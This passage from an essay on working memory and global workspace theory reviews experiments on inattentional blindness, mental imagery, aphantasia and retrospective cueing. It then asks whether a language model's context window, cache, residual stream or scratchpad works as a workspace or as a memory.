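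*Domain-Specific Control of Selective Attention* describes the first direct evidence, which Jan de Fockert and colleagues published in 2001. People classified written names as those of pop stars or politicians while ignoring the face of a pop star or politician. When remembering digits loaded their working memory more heavily, the ignored faces produced more activity in brain areas that process faces.

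De Fockert and Bremner (2011), in *Release of Inattentional Blindness by High Working Memory Load*, found that increasing the memory load could even help people notice an unexpected stimulus. This need not conflict with the alphabetising experiments. *Beyond perceptual load and dilution* describes a task in which people compare the sizes of two lines and often miss an extra stimulus that appears once without warning. People comparing lines have to ignore visual distractions, and a memory load may make that harder. People alphabetising letters had only a dot to look at, so the clover competed with the memory task.

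In *Dissociable roles of different types of working memory load in visual detection*, Konstantinou and Lavie (2013) found that different types of memory load had opposite effects on detection. During a memory delay, people searched a display and also tried to detect a masked stimulus in the periphery. Their detection sensitivity was lower when they had to remember the colours and positions of six squares rather than one, but higher when they had to remember digits in a random order rather than a fixed one.

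Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the effect of the squares to visual memory using the same visual areas as perception. In their own experiment, 22 people remembered one or four coloured squares while deciding whether a target letter was X or Z. They were slower when a nearby letter conflicted with the target than when it matched, by 134 milliseconds with one square in memory but only 104 with four. When the memory task was to silently rehearse letters instead of remembering squares, having more letters to rehearse increased the distraction. In *Effects of visual short-term memory load and attentional demand* (Konstantinou and Lavie, 2020), a larger visual load raised the contrast people needed to judge a pattern's orientation, as if the load had made the pattern fainter.

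If this explanation is right, the squares interfere with perception in the visual cortex, before the new stimulus reaches the workspace. This interference would occur whether or not working memory and the workspace are one system.

The evidence for the rest of load theory is mixed. Three meta-analyses in *The role of perceptual and cognitive load on inattentional blindness* (Matias, Belletier and colleagues, 2022) found that more demanding displays increase inattentional blindness, but the studies did not clearly support the theory's prediction about loads on cognitive control. *Increasing Working Memory Load Reduces Processing of Cross-Modal Task-Irrelevant Stimuli* (Simon, Tusch and colleagues, 2016) found that people processed irrelevant stimuli from another sense less when their memory load was larger, whereas load theory predicts they would process them more.

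Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the memory tasks. In an n-back task, people see a series of items and judge whether each matches the one n steps earlier, so they have to keep updating what they remember. *Weight and See* reports that holding a memory load without updating it improved people's identification of irrelevant faces. It suggests that visual n-back tasks reduce the processing of background pictures because people must constantly compare new images with remembered ones, which loads visual memory. This explanation works less well for a study that found the same reduction with an n-back task using sounds. A simpler possibility is that continual updating of any kind leaves less attention for other things.

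Research on the attentional blink supports the same conclusion. When two targets appear in quick succession, people often miss the second. According to *Content-Specific Working Memory Modulation of the Attentional Blink*, a memory load increases this effect in some studies but not others, and the difference seems to depend on what people are doing with the remembered items at the time. The load did not increase the effect, for example, when people only had to keep the items for later recall.

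### Whether people with larger capacities notice more

If noticing depends on spare working memory, people with more of it should notice more. The gorilla study supported this. Among viewers who counted the passes accurately, 67 per cent of those with higher working memory capacity saw the gorilla, compared with 36 per cent of those with lower capacity.

Other studies have mostly found no reliable link. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* predicted that capacity would matter most for unexpected objects near the focus of attention, but found only one weak association, in a task with a static display. *The effects of individual differences and task difficulty on inattentional blindness* (Simons and Jensen, 2009) found that making a task harder affected noticing, but people's ability to do the task did not predict who noticed.

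*Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 samples from 31 reports, found little evidence that memory or any other cognitive ability predicts whether people notice something unexpected. However, most of the abilities had been measured in only a few small samples.

These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers can surprise a person only once or twice. Whether someone notices a single surprise is a very unreliable measure of their general tendency to notice things, and random error shrinks correlations. *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities* (Frischkorn, 2024) describes a plan by Simons and others to test 2,000 people, half of them on cognitive abilities, using three different tasks. One reviewer, Ruben Arslan, simulated a trait that correlated at .26 with people's underlying tendency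 to notice, but at only .07 with whether they noticed on one occasion.

Two opposing effects could also cancel out. People with a larger working memory capacity may have more room for an unexpected object, but they may also be better at keeping irrelevant things out, as we would expect from load theory. The lack of an overall correlation therefore doesn't show that noticing and working memory use separate resources.

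### A load that weakens unconscious priming

Mao and Li (2022), in *Unconscious priming shares a common resource pool with the manipulation subsystem*, found that one kind of memory load affected unconscious processing. This suggests that memory loads do not interfere with perception only by filling the workspace, since a stimulus that never becomes conscious should not need a place there.

Participants classified shapes as ellipses or diamonds. Just before each shape, another ellipse or diamond, the prime, appeared for 33 milliseconds between two masks. People usually respond faster when the prime matches the target, even if they cannot see the prime. Between these trials, participants did one of two memory tasks. In the holding task, they remembered one digit or six. In the updating task, they judged whether each digit matched the previous one (1-back) or the one three steps earlier (3-back).

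| Memory task | Priming with low load | Priming with high load |
|---|---|---|
| Holding digits | 27 ms | 25 ms |
| Updating digits | 32 ms | 5 ms |

Mao and Li measured priming as the average response time after a conflicting prime minus the average after a matching one. The 22 participants performed close to chance when asked to identify the primes. Mao and Li conclude that holding information in working memory and manipulating it use separate pools of attention, and that unconscious priming uses the pool for manipulation.

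The load that most clearly makes people miss visible objects also weakens the effect of objects they cannot see. This agrees with the earlier finding that remembering five digits made people less precise about an unseen square. These results make it harder to treat interference from a memory task as a sign that a stimulus needs the workspace.

Slower responses may explain the result. The 3-back task slowed people's responses to the shapes by about 120 milliseconds, while holding six digits slowed them by only about 5. If the influence of a masked prime fades quickly, some of it may have faded before people responded during the 3-back task. Ruling this out would require comparing equally fast responses under both loads.

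Other evidence also suggests that unseen stimuli use attention. In *Attentional Load Modulates Responses of Human Primary Visual Cortex to Invisible Stimuli*, people looked for letters while pictures they could not see appeared to the side. The visual cortex's response to the pictures depended on how demanding the letter task was. In *The attentional cost of inattentional blindness* (2008), 97 of 165 people doing a visual task missed an object that moved across the display. The object reduced accuracy at the task only among those who missed it. If awareness of the object had taken up capacity that the task needed, accuracy should have fallen more among those who noticed it.

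Workspace theorists can accept all this if attention comes before the workspace. Attention would strengthen some signals, and only the strongest would cause ignition. A demanding memory task could then weaken an unseen prime and keep a visible clover from becoming conscious for the same reason. But the shared resource would be attention, so the interference would no longer show that memory itself occupies the workspace.

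### Whether people saw the object and forgot it

In all these experiments, people report an unexpected object only after it has appeared, so they might see it but forget it before they are asked. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe called this inattentional amnesia. It is especially concerning when the experimenter has deliberately filled people's memory, because they might see the clover but have no room to store it. This could not happen on the identity view, which holds that being conscious of the clover already means having it in working memory. Block could accept the possibility, because he thinks people experience more than the workspace can hold.

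Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, looked for signs of forgetting. Twenty people wearing headsets rode a virtual bus for about a minute at a time and tracked one of three flying bees for money. The bees flew in front of bus stops that displayed a picture, intact at three stops and scrambled at seven. After each ride, people rated how clearly they had seen the picture and tried to pick it out from four pictures.

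Although participants knew the questions were coming, they gave the lowest visibility rating on 91.5 per cent of 40 rides. On those rides they chose the right picture 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They had looked towards each intact picture for an average of 1.4 seconds. When they later watched recordings of the same rides and attended to the bus stops, they saw the pictures clearly 97.5 per cent of the time.

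If people had seen the pictures and gradually forgotten them, longer gaps before the question should have lowered the ratings. The data were about 25 times as likely if the gap made no difference as if it did. Hirschhorn and colleagues acknowledge that several seconds always passed after the last intact picture, so the memory might already have faded completely. They think this is unlikely because half the pictures were upsetting, and some people were horrified to learn what they had missed.

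In an experiment by Ward and Scholl, people failed to report an unexpected object while it was still on the screen, which slow forgetting cannot explain. In the alphabetising experiments, shortening the wait before the question from 1.5 seconds to half a second made little difference. An experience that vanished almost immediately could still go undetected in all these tests.

People may also see more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people tended to say "no" when unsure, so some who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still answer questions about the object's location or colour better than chance. A memory load might make people more reluctant to say "yes", as well as reduce what they see. This is a weakness of the clover experiments, which counted people as noticing only if they said "yes". It matters less for Konstantinou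 and Lavie's detection experiment, which measured sensitivity.

### Why a shared bottleneck is not identity

If working memory and the workspace are the same limited system, a full working memory should impair conscious perception. But finding this impairment would not show that they are the same system. Even if they were separate, a memory task could make people miss things by occupying the visual cortex, suppressing the response to new events, or using attention that both memory and perception need.

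Finding that a memory load doesn't interfere with noticing would be more informative than finding that it does. The closest finding is that some memory loads make people notice more. Carruthers could say that the remembered digits push the instruction to ignore distractions out of the workspace, which makes it easier for a distraction to get in. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the identity view compatible with either result unless its defenders specify in advance what a load will displace.

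A stricter test would check whether each item held in memory reduces the number of new items a person can notice by exactly one. If someone can hold four items when doing nothing else, and memory and awareness share those four places, then holding three should leave room to become conscious of one new item but not two, whether the new items are sights or sounds. Noticing a second should push one of the others out of memory. If memory and awareness instead share a supply of attention, both would more likely decline gradually, with no fixed ratio between items remembered and items noticed.

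## Whether remembered items are experienced during the delay

Someone keeping a phone number in mind usually feels conscious of it the whole time. According to *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop*, William James more or less identified primary memory, a forerunner of working memory, with the contents of consciousness. Memory-load experiments cannot test whether this feeling is accurate, because they measure what people notice around them rather than how they experience the remembered items.

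### What a report can reveal

Suppose someone sees a red square, remembers it for five seconds and then says that it was red. They may have experienced the square when it appeared, pictured it or silently said "red" during the delay, and experienced it again when asked about it. Any of these could happen without the others. The delay matters most here because the identity view requires the item to stay conscious throughout, while Dehaene and Baars allow it to leave consciousness and return.

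The answer "red" doesn't show whether a person experienced the color during the delay, because the question could have reactivated a dormant memory. Asking during the delay has a similar problem, because the question draws attention to the item. If people are asked afterwards what the delay was like, the accuracy of their answers depends on how well they remember their experience.

People may also mistake being aware of a memory task for being aware of what is in memory. Jacobs and Silvanto (2015) draw this distinction in *How is working memory content consciously experienced?* A person can know that they are trying to remember a tilt without picturing it. The feeling of "keeping something in mind" might therefore come partly from the effort to remember.

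*Metacognition of Working Memory Performance* (Garcia, Bhangal and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments on rehearsal in which people experienced images of the remembered items as separate, repeated events, spread evenly over the delay. The events were more frequent when people had more to remember or saw distracting stimuli. Garcia and colleagues compare this to silently singing a song, which lasts for some time although the singer experiences only one word at a time. These findings fit Baars and Franklin's series of broadcasts better than they fit continuous experience of the whole list. But people may report only the most noticeable moments, and a fainter experience could fill the gaps.

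In their own experiment, people remembered two letters for four seconds, then pressed the button for one of them and rated their urge to make a mistake. The urge was stronger when the cue was one letter and the correct button was for the other. People can evidently give consistent ratings after every trial of a memory task, but these ratings concern the response, not the experience of the letters during the delay.

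### Tasks that dull mental images

Baddeley and Andrade (2000), in *Working memory and the vividness of imagery*, asked people how vivid their mental images were while a second task occupied either the phonological loop or the visuospatial sketchpad. Some images were of new visual patterns or tone sequences that people had just seen or heard. Sketchpad tasks mainly reduced the vividness of visual images, and loop tasks mainly reduced the vividness of auditory ones. The same pattern appeared when people formed images from long-term memory, although the familiarity and meaningfulness of the material also affected their vividness.

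This is good evidence that the loop and the sketchpad contribute to conscious images. If the second tasks had only made people less attentive, they should have dulled both kinds of image equally. However, people may have expected a visual task to interfere with a visual image and adjusted their ratings accordingly. The experiments also concern images that people formed on request, and someone who just has to remember a pattern might not form an image of it.

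### The conscious-copy model

Jacobs and Silvanto propose that people never experience a stored memory directly. In their model, a person usually experiences a stimulus first, and its representation becomes unconscious when it enters working memory. The stored trace can then guide attention, or a choice between two answers, without becoming conscious. If the person wants to examine or change the remembered item, the brain creates a conscious copy of the trace. Changes to the copy can update the original trace or form a new one.

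For Cowan and Oberauer, by contrast, attention makes the stored item itself conscious. Jacobs and Silvanto compare this to looking at a scene through a window, and their own model to looking at a painting of the scene. The painting can leave things out, and it stays the same if the scene later changes.

Jacobs and Silvanto's main evidence is the experiment in which distractors appeared while people remembered the tilt of a pattern. Visible distractors tilted 40 degrees away from the pattern made people's answers less accurate but did not make the memory seem less vivid. Jacobs and Silvanto argue that if people experienced the memory trace directly, damage to it should also have affected their experience. They consider whether people might instead have two ways of reading a single trace, like two ways of finding a library book, but reply that a book with missing pages is unreadable however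 you find it. This reply would not apply if the distractor only shifted the remembered tilt, as Persuh and colleagues suggest, because the trace would then be changed but not degraded.

Other evidence comes from how memories affect perception. Picturing something makes it harder to detect a real object in the same place, whether or not the two look alike, which is called the Perky effect after a 1910 study. Merely remembering an item instead draws attention to matching objects and helps them become conscious. Jacobs and Silvanto think conscious imagery and memory storage require separate representations, since an image has to suppress visual input so that people do not confuse imagination with perception, whereas a stored item is useful for guiding perception.

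These results show that picturing an item and storing it can have different effects, but one trace might produce both, depending on how active it is. Jacobs and Silvanto object that a single memory would then have to be in two states at once. The synaptic model of memory makes this more plausible, because strengthened connections and renewed firing can carry the same item at the same time. A more distinctive prediction of the copy model is that damage to the original trace should leave the experience intact once the copy exists.

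Jacobs and Silvanto call the evidence from brain scans inconclusive. Several studies have found similar activity in early visual cortex when people remember a pattern and when they imagine one. But people in most imagery experiments imagine something they have just seen, so the activity could come from the memory rather than the image. Kaas and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by having people imagine movement after seeing only still pictures. Activity rose in an area that processes movement and fell in early visual areas. Other studies had found that these early areas were more active when people remembered movement. This difference between imagining and remembering supports the model, though it depends on comparing different experiments.

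A later article, *Attention, working memory, and phenomenal experience of WM content*, proposes a more direct comparison. Participants would remember one item from a display while distractors appeared. In one condition they would try to experience the item throughout the delay, and in the other they would only have to remember it. Researchers could then compare patterns of brain activity between the conditions. They would still need to separate the effects of experience from those of effort, since keeping an image in mind for several seconds is harder than remembering the item in whatever way comes naturally.

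If the model is right, working memory is distinct from the workspace and supplies it with material for the conscious copy. The model is also consistent with Dehaene's view that deliberate manipulation requires consciousness, because in the model such manipulation requires the conscious copy.

### Rating awareness during the delay

*The Two Lives of Visual Working Memory* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea with 216 people. They saw a display of items, rated their awareness of it during the delay and then judged whether something had changed. When the items were larger and varied more in size, people gave higher awareness ratings but judged changes less accurately. People who reported more vivid imagery on a questionnaire also gave higher awareness ratings, but they were no more accurate.

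The proposed explanation is that people store an unconscious trace of the individual items alongside a conscious representation of the whole display. The ratings are more informative than most because people gave them before the memory test. But awareness did predict accuracy to some extent, and people could have drawn on different parts of a single memory, such as overall size for the rating and individual items for the judgement. Because everyone had to rate their awareness during the delay, the experiment also cannot show whether they would have been conscious of the display without being asked.

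### Remembering without mental images

People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images. If remembering something visual required picturing it throughout the delay, they should have serious difficulty with visual memory tasks. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* finds no overall impairment on simple working memory tasks, though people with aphantasia have done worse on some tasks that require fine visual detail.

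People with weak imagery may remember the items in another way, for example by describing a tilt as "two o'clock" and repeating the words. They report using verbal strategies more often. Irrelevant visual input also disrupts memory in people with strong imagery but not in those with weak imagery, which suggests that the two groups do the task differently. Someone repeating "two o'clock" would still be conscious of words that give the answer, so normal accuracy alone does not show that the memory was unconscious.

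Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, looked for visual memories in the brain instead. Their questionnaire asked people to picture 16 things and rate each image from 1 to 5. Total scores averaged 70.7 in the strong-imagery group and 40.75, or about 2.5 per image, in the weak-imagery group, with 20 people in each. In the scanner, participants saw two striped patterns, learned which one to remember, and after ten seconds rotated another pattern to match it.

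Weber and colleagues could reconstruct the remembered tilt from activity in early visual cortex during the delay equally well in both groups. In each group, reconstruction quality was also related to how precisely people remembered the tilt. So a detailed visual signal can apparently support memory in people who experience little or no imagery, as Jacobs and Silvanto would expect.

The result does not rule out conscious storage in some other form. People who remember a tilt by attending to a position on an imagined clock face might produce activity in visual cortex that reflects that position. The weak-imagery group also included many people with some imagery, and a comparison of two groups of 20 could miss a modest difference.

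People with aphantasia might also have images that they cannot consciously access. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses a study by Liu and Bartolomeo in which people answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as other people but slower on everything except spatial questions. In a memory task that was supposed to require imagery, one person with aphantasia performed normally except on trials that required great precision, but had little insight into their own performance. An unconscious image could explain this pattern, but so could a non-visual strategy that works only on the easier trials.

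### Block's overflow argument

Remembered items might be less conscious during a delay than they seem, but Block argues that when people first see something, they experience more than working memory can hold. *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?* calls this the phenomenal overflow argument. The argument relies mainly on Sperling's experiments, in which people could report about four of twelve letters, but could report most of any one row if a tone indicated that row just after the letters were shown. People also tend to say that they saw all the letters. Block accepts these reports and concludes that people experienced the individual letters, although most of the letters never entered working memory.

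Block (2011) distinguishes three kinds of short-term visual memory. Iconic memory is the brief sensory memory in Sperling's experiments. Fragile short-term memory also holds more than working memory, which lasts longer and "probably requires categorization". On Block's view, a theory that equates experience with working memory therefore leaves out most of what people experience.

The argument needs a further step, because retaining information about a letter is different from experiencing it. In *Attention and Iconic Memory*, the philosopher Ian Phillips separates how much of a brief scene people remember, how much they attend to and how much they consciously see. Early psychologists such as James Cattell treated the three as the same and took the limit on memory to be the limit on consciousness. Block rejects that assumption, but his own argument assumes that the tone only selects from letters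 people had already experienced.

Carruthers denies this in his reply in *The Global Workspace*. He thinks that people at first experience only the gist and a few of the letters. The tone could then make other letters conscious by drawing attention to them. On this view, people would be right to say that they had seen an array of letters, but wrong to think they had seen every letter's shape. Carruthers also holds that nothing enters the workspace without attention, yet he says that people process gist independently of focused attention. His account therefore needs a more diffuse kind of attention to get the gist into the workspace.

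Prinz takes a position between these two. He holds that a perceptual representation becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, even if working memory never stores it. All twelve letters could then be conscious because each was available for storage, although people could store only about four. Carruthers requires more, since he thinks a representation can be too faint for attention to bring it into the workspace.

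Prinz holds that experiencing an item depends on whether a perceptual representation of it is currently available, so a stored item need not be experienced. This is difficult to test because a letter that a person reports has already entered working memory, so the report cannot show that availability alone would have been enough for experience.

### Making a stimulus conscious after it has gone

The disagreement between Block and Carruthers depends partly on whether a cue can make something conscious after it has disappeared. *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* (Sergent, Wyart and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a single striped patch, faint enough that people sometimes missed it. When a cue drew attention to the patch's location 100 to 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared, people were better at detecting it and judging its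 tilt, and they rated it as more visible. Working memory had room for a single patch, so limited capacity could not explain why people missed it without the cue.

The cue might have helped people retain a patch they had already seen, rather than made them see it. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tried to separate these possibilities by having 17 people turn a second patch to match the first. They treated the errors as a mixture of guesses and informed answers. If G is the proportion of guesses and x is the error, the probability of each error is

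p(x) = G/(2π) + (1 − G)f(x)

The first term is the same for every error because a guess is equally likely to be any tilt. In the second term, f is a bell-shaped curve centred on the correct answer, and a narrower curve means more precise memory. A cue that protected a patch from fading should narrow the curve, while a cue that made a missed patch conscious should reduce G.

Without a cue, people guessed on about 45 per cent of trials. A cue on the correct side reduced guessing even when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch, though less than at 100 milliseconds. It did not measurably change the precision of the other answers. Thibault and colleagues conclude that attention brought an unconscious sensory trace into the workspace, and that the same might happen in Sperling's experiments.

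Block could reply that people experienced the patch briefly and then suddenly forgot it completely unless the cue came in time. Such forgetting would increase guessing without making the remaining answers less precise, so the analysis cannot exclude it. The visibility ratings cannot exclude it either, because people gave them after the cue.

The cue, a brief dimming of a ring around the place where the patch had been, may also have worked without attention. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* points out that the ring's edges might interfere with the trace of the patch, and that dimming the ring would reduce the interference. Thibault and colleagues found that people performed better with the correct cue than with no cue, but this does not rule out reduced interference, because the ring was also undimmed on trials without a cue.

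Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, avoided this difficulty by using a spoken cue. A written word appeared for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked it. About a fifth of a second later, people heard a related or unrelated word, such as "porcupine" or "automaton" after "hedgehog". Hearing a related word helped them identify the written word and detect that there had been one, mainly at the longer durations. It did not help them say whether the written word was in capitals or, in another experiment, where it had appeared.

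If people had glimpsed a few letters and used "porcupine" to work out the rest, they should usually also have known where the letters were. But when people identified the word, they were right about its position 98.5 per cent of the time after an unrelated cue and only 85.7 per cent after a related one. In further experiments, the cue was the written word itself, spoken aloud. Hearing it beforehand helped people detect the word and judge whether it was in capitals, while hearing it afterwards helped only with detection. Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the later cue made the word's meaning conscious after the masks had disrupted its visual details.

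It is less clear that people experienced seeing the word. If "porcupine" matched an unconscious trace of "hedgehog", it might have felt familiar, and people might have taken that feeling as a sign that they had seen something. This would raise their visibility ratings only when there had been a word, so it would also look like better detection. Because Carruthers limits phenomenal experience to fine-grained perceptual content, he could say that people had conscious access to the meaning of "hedgehog" without visually experiencing the word.

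If the cues did bring unconscious traces into consciousness, memory can supply the workspace with content that didn't enter it at first, similar to what IDA's buffers do. This would weaken the overflow argument, because the tone in Sperling's experiment could have made letters conscious rather than selecting from letters people already experienced. But Sperling's letters were much easier to see than a patch at the threshold of visibility, so people may have experienced more of them from the start.

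The traces in these experiments also had to last less than half a second before the cue, whereas people in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* located unseen squares after four seconds. Carruthers can assign the shorter-lived traces to the fragile store that he excludes from working memory, but Baars and Franklin would count them as working memory.

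## Whether a context window or scratchpad is a workspace or a memory

A large language model can quote accurately from a long document in its context window, and it can solve hard problems by writing intermediate steps in a scratchpad. Both abilities resemble working memory. Either may also involve something like a global workspace, depending on which parts of the model can use the stored information and when. This is easier to determine in a model than in the brain, because engineers know which parts of a model can read from which others.

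### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). By the last layer, it yields a score for every possible next token.

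The layers contain feedforward networks, which process each position in the text separately, and attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. For attention, the current position produces a query, q. Each position s that the model can attend to has a key, k_s, and a value, v_s. The better the key matches the query, the more weight the value gets:

weight of s = exp(q·k_s/√d) / Σ exp(q·k_r/√d)

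Here d is the length of the keys, and the sum covers all available positions r. The model combines the values in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the residual stream. If there were only two positions, with scores (q·k_s/√d) of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer does this many times in parallel, using different queries, keys and values.

After the last layer, the model picks a token, which becomes the input at the next position. It usually keeps the earlier keys and values in a cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

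Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed at an earlier position, but layer 10 cannot. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

### What a workspace would need

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, so that researchers could check AI systems for them. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with these indicators, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts.

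Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. The system needs specialised modules that can work in parallel. It needs a workspace of limited capacity, with a form of attention that selects what enters. The contents of the workspace must be available to all the modules. Finally, what enters next must depend partly on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to call on one module after another during a complex task.

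None of these indicators specifies how long the workspace has to keep a content. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare several such lists in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) and show that theorists disagree about this. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai require the workspace to copy a selected content and broadcast it immediately. Arthur Juliani and colleagues require it to maintain and manipulate information over time, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree. Every workspace is also a working memory under this second definition, whereas under VanRullen and Kanai's a workspace could lose a content immediately after broadcasting it.

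### Five places where a model keeps information

| Store | Limited capacity | Competition for entry | Broadcast | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Only in total length | No | Available at every later position | Until the text drops out |
| Cached keys and values | Only in total length | No | Available on request, but not to lower layers | Until the text drops out |
| Residual stream | Fixed size | Partial | To higher layers only | One position |
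| Scratchpad | One new token at a time | Yes | To every layer at the next position | Until the text drops out |
| Memory files | Very large | When the agent saves or loads text | Only after loading | Between sessions |

The context window is most like a page of notes. Whatever the user types goes in, and if the window fills up, the program typically drops or summarises older text. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, do not count this kind of limit as a workspace bottleneck, because text does not compete for entry on importance. They also do not count simply rereading a long history as persistence.

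The context window is a stronger candidate for a workspace if availability is enough for broadcast. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines being in the workspace as being available to influence a wide range of cognitive processes. By that definition, the whole context window might qualify, since the model can attend to any of it. Dehaene's theory instead requires a content to have ignited the workspace, and most of the text in a long window has little effect on any given token. Attention is also a matter of degree, and one part of a layer can give a word a large weight while another gives it almost none. This is closer to Daniel Dennett's view that contents can have more or less "fame in the brain" than to all-or-none ignition.

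The cached keys and values contain more than the text. For example, they can record whether "bank" meant a river bank or a financial one. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve any earlier representation from a low enough layer, so the model's workspace does not have to maintain information from one token to the next. They compare this to activity-silent memory in people.

A simplified form of attention shows how close the mathematics is. If the model used the raw match q·k_s as the weight, it would retrieve

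Σ v_s(k_s·q) = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ)q = Wq

The matrix W works like a set of connection strengths. Each new item adds v_s k_sᵀ to it, which strengthens the connections between the active parts of the key and the active parts of the value. A later cue q retrieves the values whose keys it matches, although nothing has been active in the meantime. Real transformers store each item's key and value separately, which reduces interference between items. Their traces don't fade, unlike those in the synaptic model of memory.

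Dehaene also thinks an item cannot be manipulated while it is dormant. Similarly, a standard transformer never changes the keys and values of an earlier position. To calculate with them, it must retrieve them into the current residual stream and store the result at a new position. By Dehaene's standard, the cache is therefore memory, and only what attention retrieves from it could be in a workspace.

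The residual stream is a better candidate for the workspace, because many components write to it and read from it. Butlin and colleagues found this idea unconvincing. They doubted that the stream is a bottleneck, since it is as large as the input to the first layer. Their main objection was that information never returns to the components that supplied it. If a module is a component in one layer, its output reaches only the layers above. If a module extends through all the layers, we can't distinguish the modules from the workspace.

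Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do anything a network with feedback loops can do, for as many steps as there are layers. The dispute is therefore about whether a broadcast has to return to the same modules or only has to reach later ones that can do similar work. They do not know whether the difference matters for the theory's functional predictions.

But the residual stream does not persist. At the next position, the model starts with a new vector for the latest token and has to retrieve everything else through attention. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's workspace may change more abruptly from token to token than a human one does from moment to moment. They identify this workspace with the J-space, a small part of what the stream carries, which holds tens of concepts at each position. If they are right, a transformer separates broadcast from storage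 more clearly than the brain does, with the residual stream doing only the first and the cache only the second.

A scratchpad is part of the context window, but its text gets there through a competition in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. That token can then influence every layer at the next position, from the bottom up, and later positions can attend to it. A written token therefore meets all four tests in some form. But a workspace should select whatever matters most for the current task, whereas this competition selects the next token in the text, which is often "the" or a comma.

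An agent's memory files are more like long-term memory. Tait and colleagues cite Anthropic's memory tool, which stores files that persist between sessions. An agent can revise these files, but they don't affect the model until the agent loads them into the context window. Dehaene and Naccache urge caution in comparing language models with the human mind, partly because the models lack an enduring episodic memory. Memory files only partly make up for this lack, because they usually describe an earlier session rather than record the model's internal states during it.

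### Written tokens and silent rehearsal

A model that reads back its own output seems to be doing something like silent rehearsal. In 1975, Baddeley, Neil Thomson and Mary Buchanan found that people can remember about as many words as they can say in two seconds:

span ≈ words per second × 2

Someone who says three words a second should remember about six. With longer words, the same person might say only two a second and remember about four. The proposed explanation is that sounds in the loop fade within about two seconds, so people can keep only as many words as they can repeat before the first one is gone.

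Experiments that blocked inner speech support this explanation. When people had to keep saying something irrelevant, the length of written words no longer affected how many they remembered, presumably because they could not convert the words into inner speech. Length still mattered for words they heard. Later researchers have questioned the law because, for some other sets of words, the time needed to say them did not affect recall.

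A two-second limit would also help Baars and Franklin's model explain the limit on digits. If each conscious cycle refreshed one digit and took as long as Madl and colleagues estimated, a person could refresh between five and seven digits before the first one faded. This is close to the usual span, although the model would still need an explanation for why longer words take longer cycles.

A written token does not fade in this way. The model can still attend to a phone number ten thousand tokens later, though it may fail to pick it out from everything else in the window. Writing the number again might make it easier to find, but isn't needed to keep it from fading.

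Token feedback helps mainly by adding serial steps. Suppose a model with 80 layers must multiply 17 by 24. If it answers immediately, the calculation has to fit into 80 layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can read both results back in at the first layer and use all 80 layers again to add them. Writing n tokens before the answer allows up to 80(n + 1) layers of processing in sequence. This is more like working through a problem in inner speech than repeating a phone number to remember it, and it resembles the inner speech loop in Baars and Franklin's cycle.

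Each token carries very little information, however. A token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), and usually less because some tokens are much more likely than others. A residual stream of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as many, although the model cannot use them all independently. The rest remains partly available through the cache, but only to layers at the same level or higher.

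Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading tokens may count as one way a model computes with its workspace. The workspace could then go through any number of steps, but it would have to pass its results through a narrow channel at every token. By contrast, recurrent activity in the brain can sustain and develop a thought without putting it into words.

### Removing or replacing written reasoning

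Removing or changing a model's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to blocking a person's inner speech. If this reasoning works like rehearsal, removing it should make the model lose access to the problem. If it mainly adds steps, the model should still have access to the problem but do worse when the solution takes many steps.

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues reported an experiment that tested whether a language model can work in steps without writing them in words. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on school maths problems. The version that wrote out its steps solved 42.9 per cent, and the version that answered directly solved 16.5 per cent. Another version fed the vector from the top of the residual stream straight back in as the next input, without converting it into a token, and solved 34.1 per cent, so feedback helped even without words. On a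 logic task that required more searching, this version scored 97.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. Removing the 17-bit limit can evidently help, but written steps worked better on the maths problems, perhaps because they are easier to learn.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that passes its vector through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token. More repetitions improved its results on reasoning tasks without generating extra tokens. Because these layers receive their own earlier output, much of Butlin and colleagues' objection that a standard transformer is not recurrent does not apply to this design.

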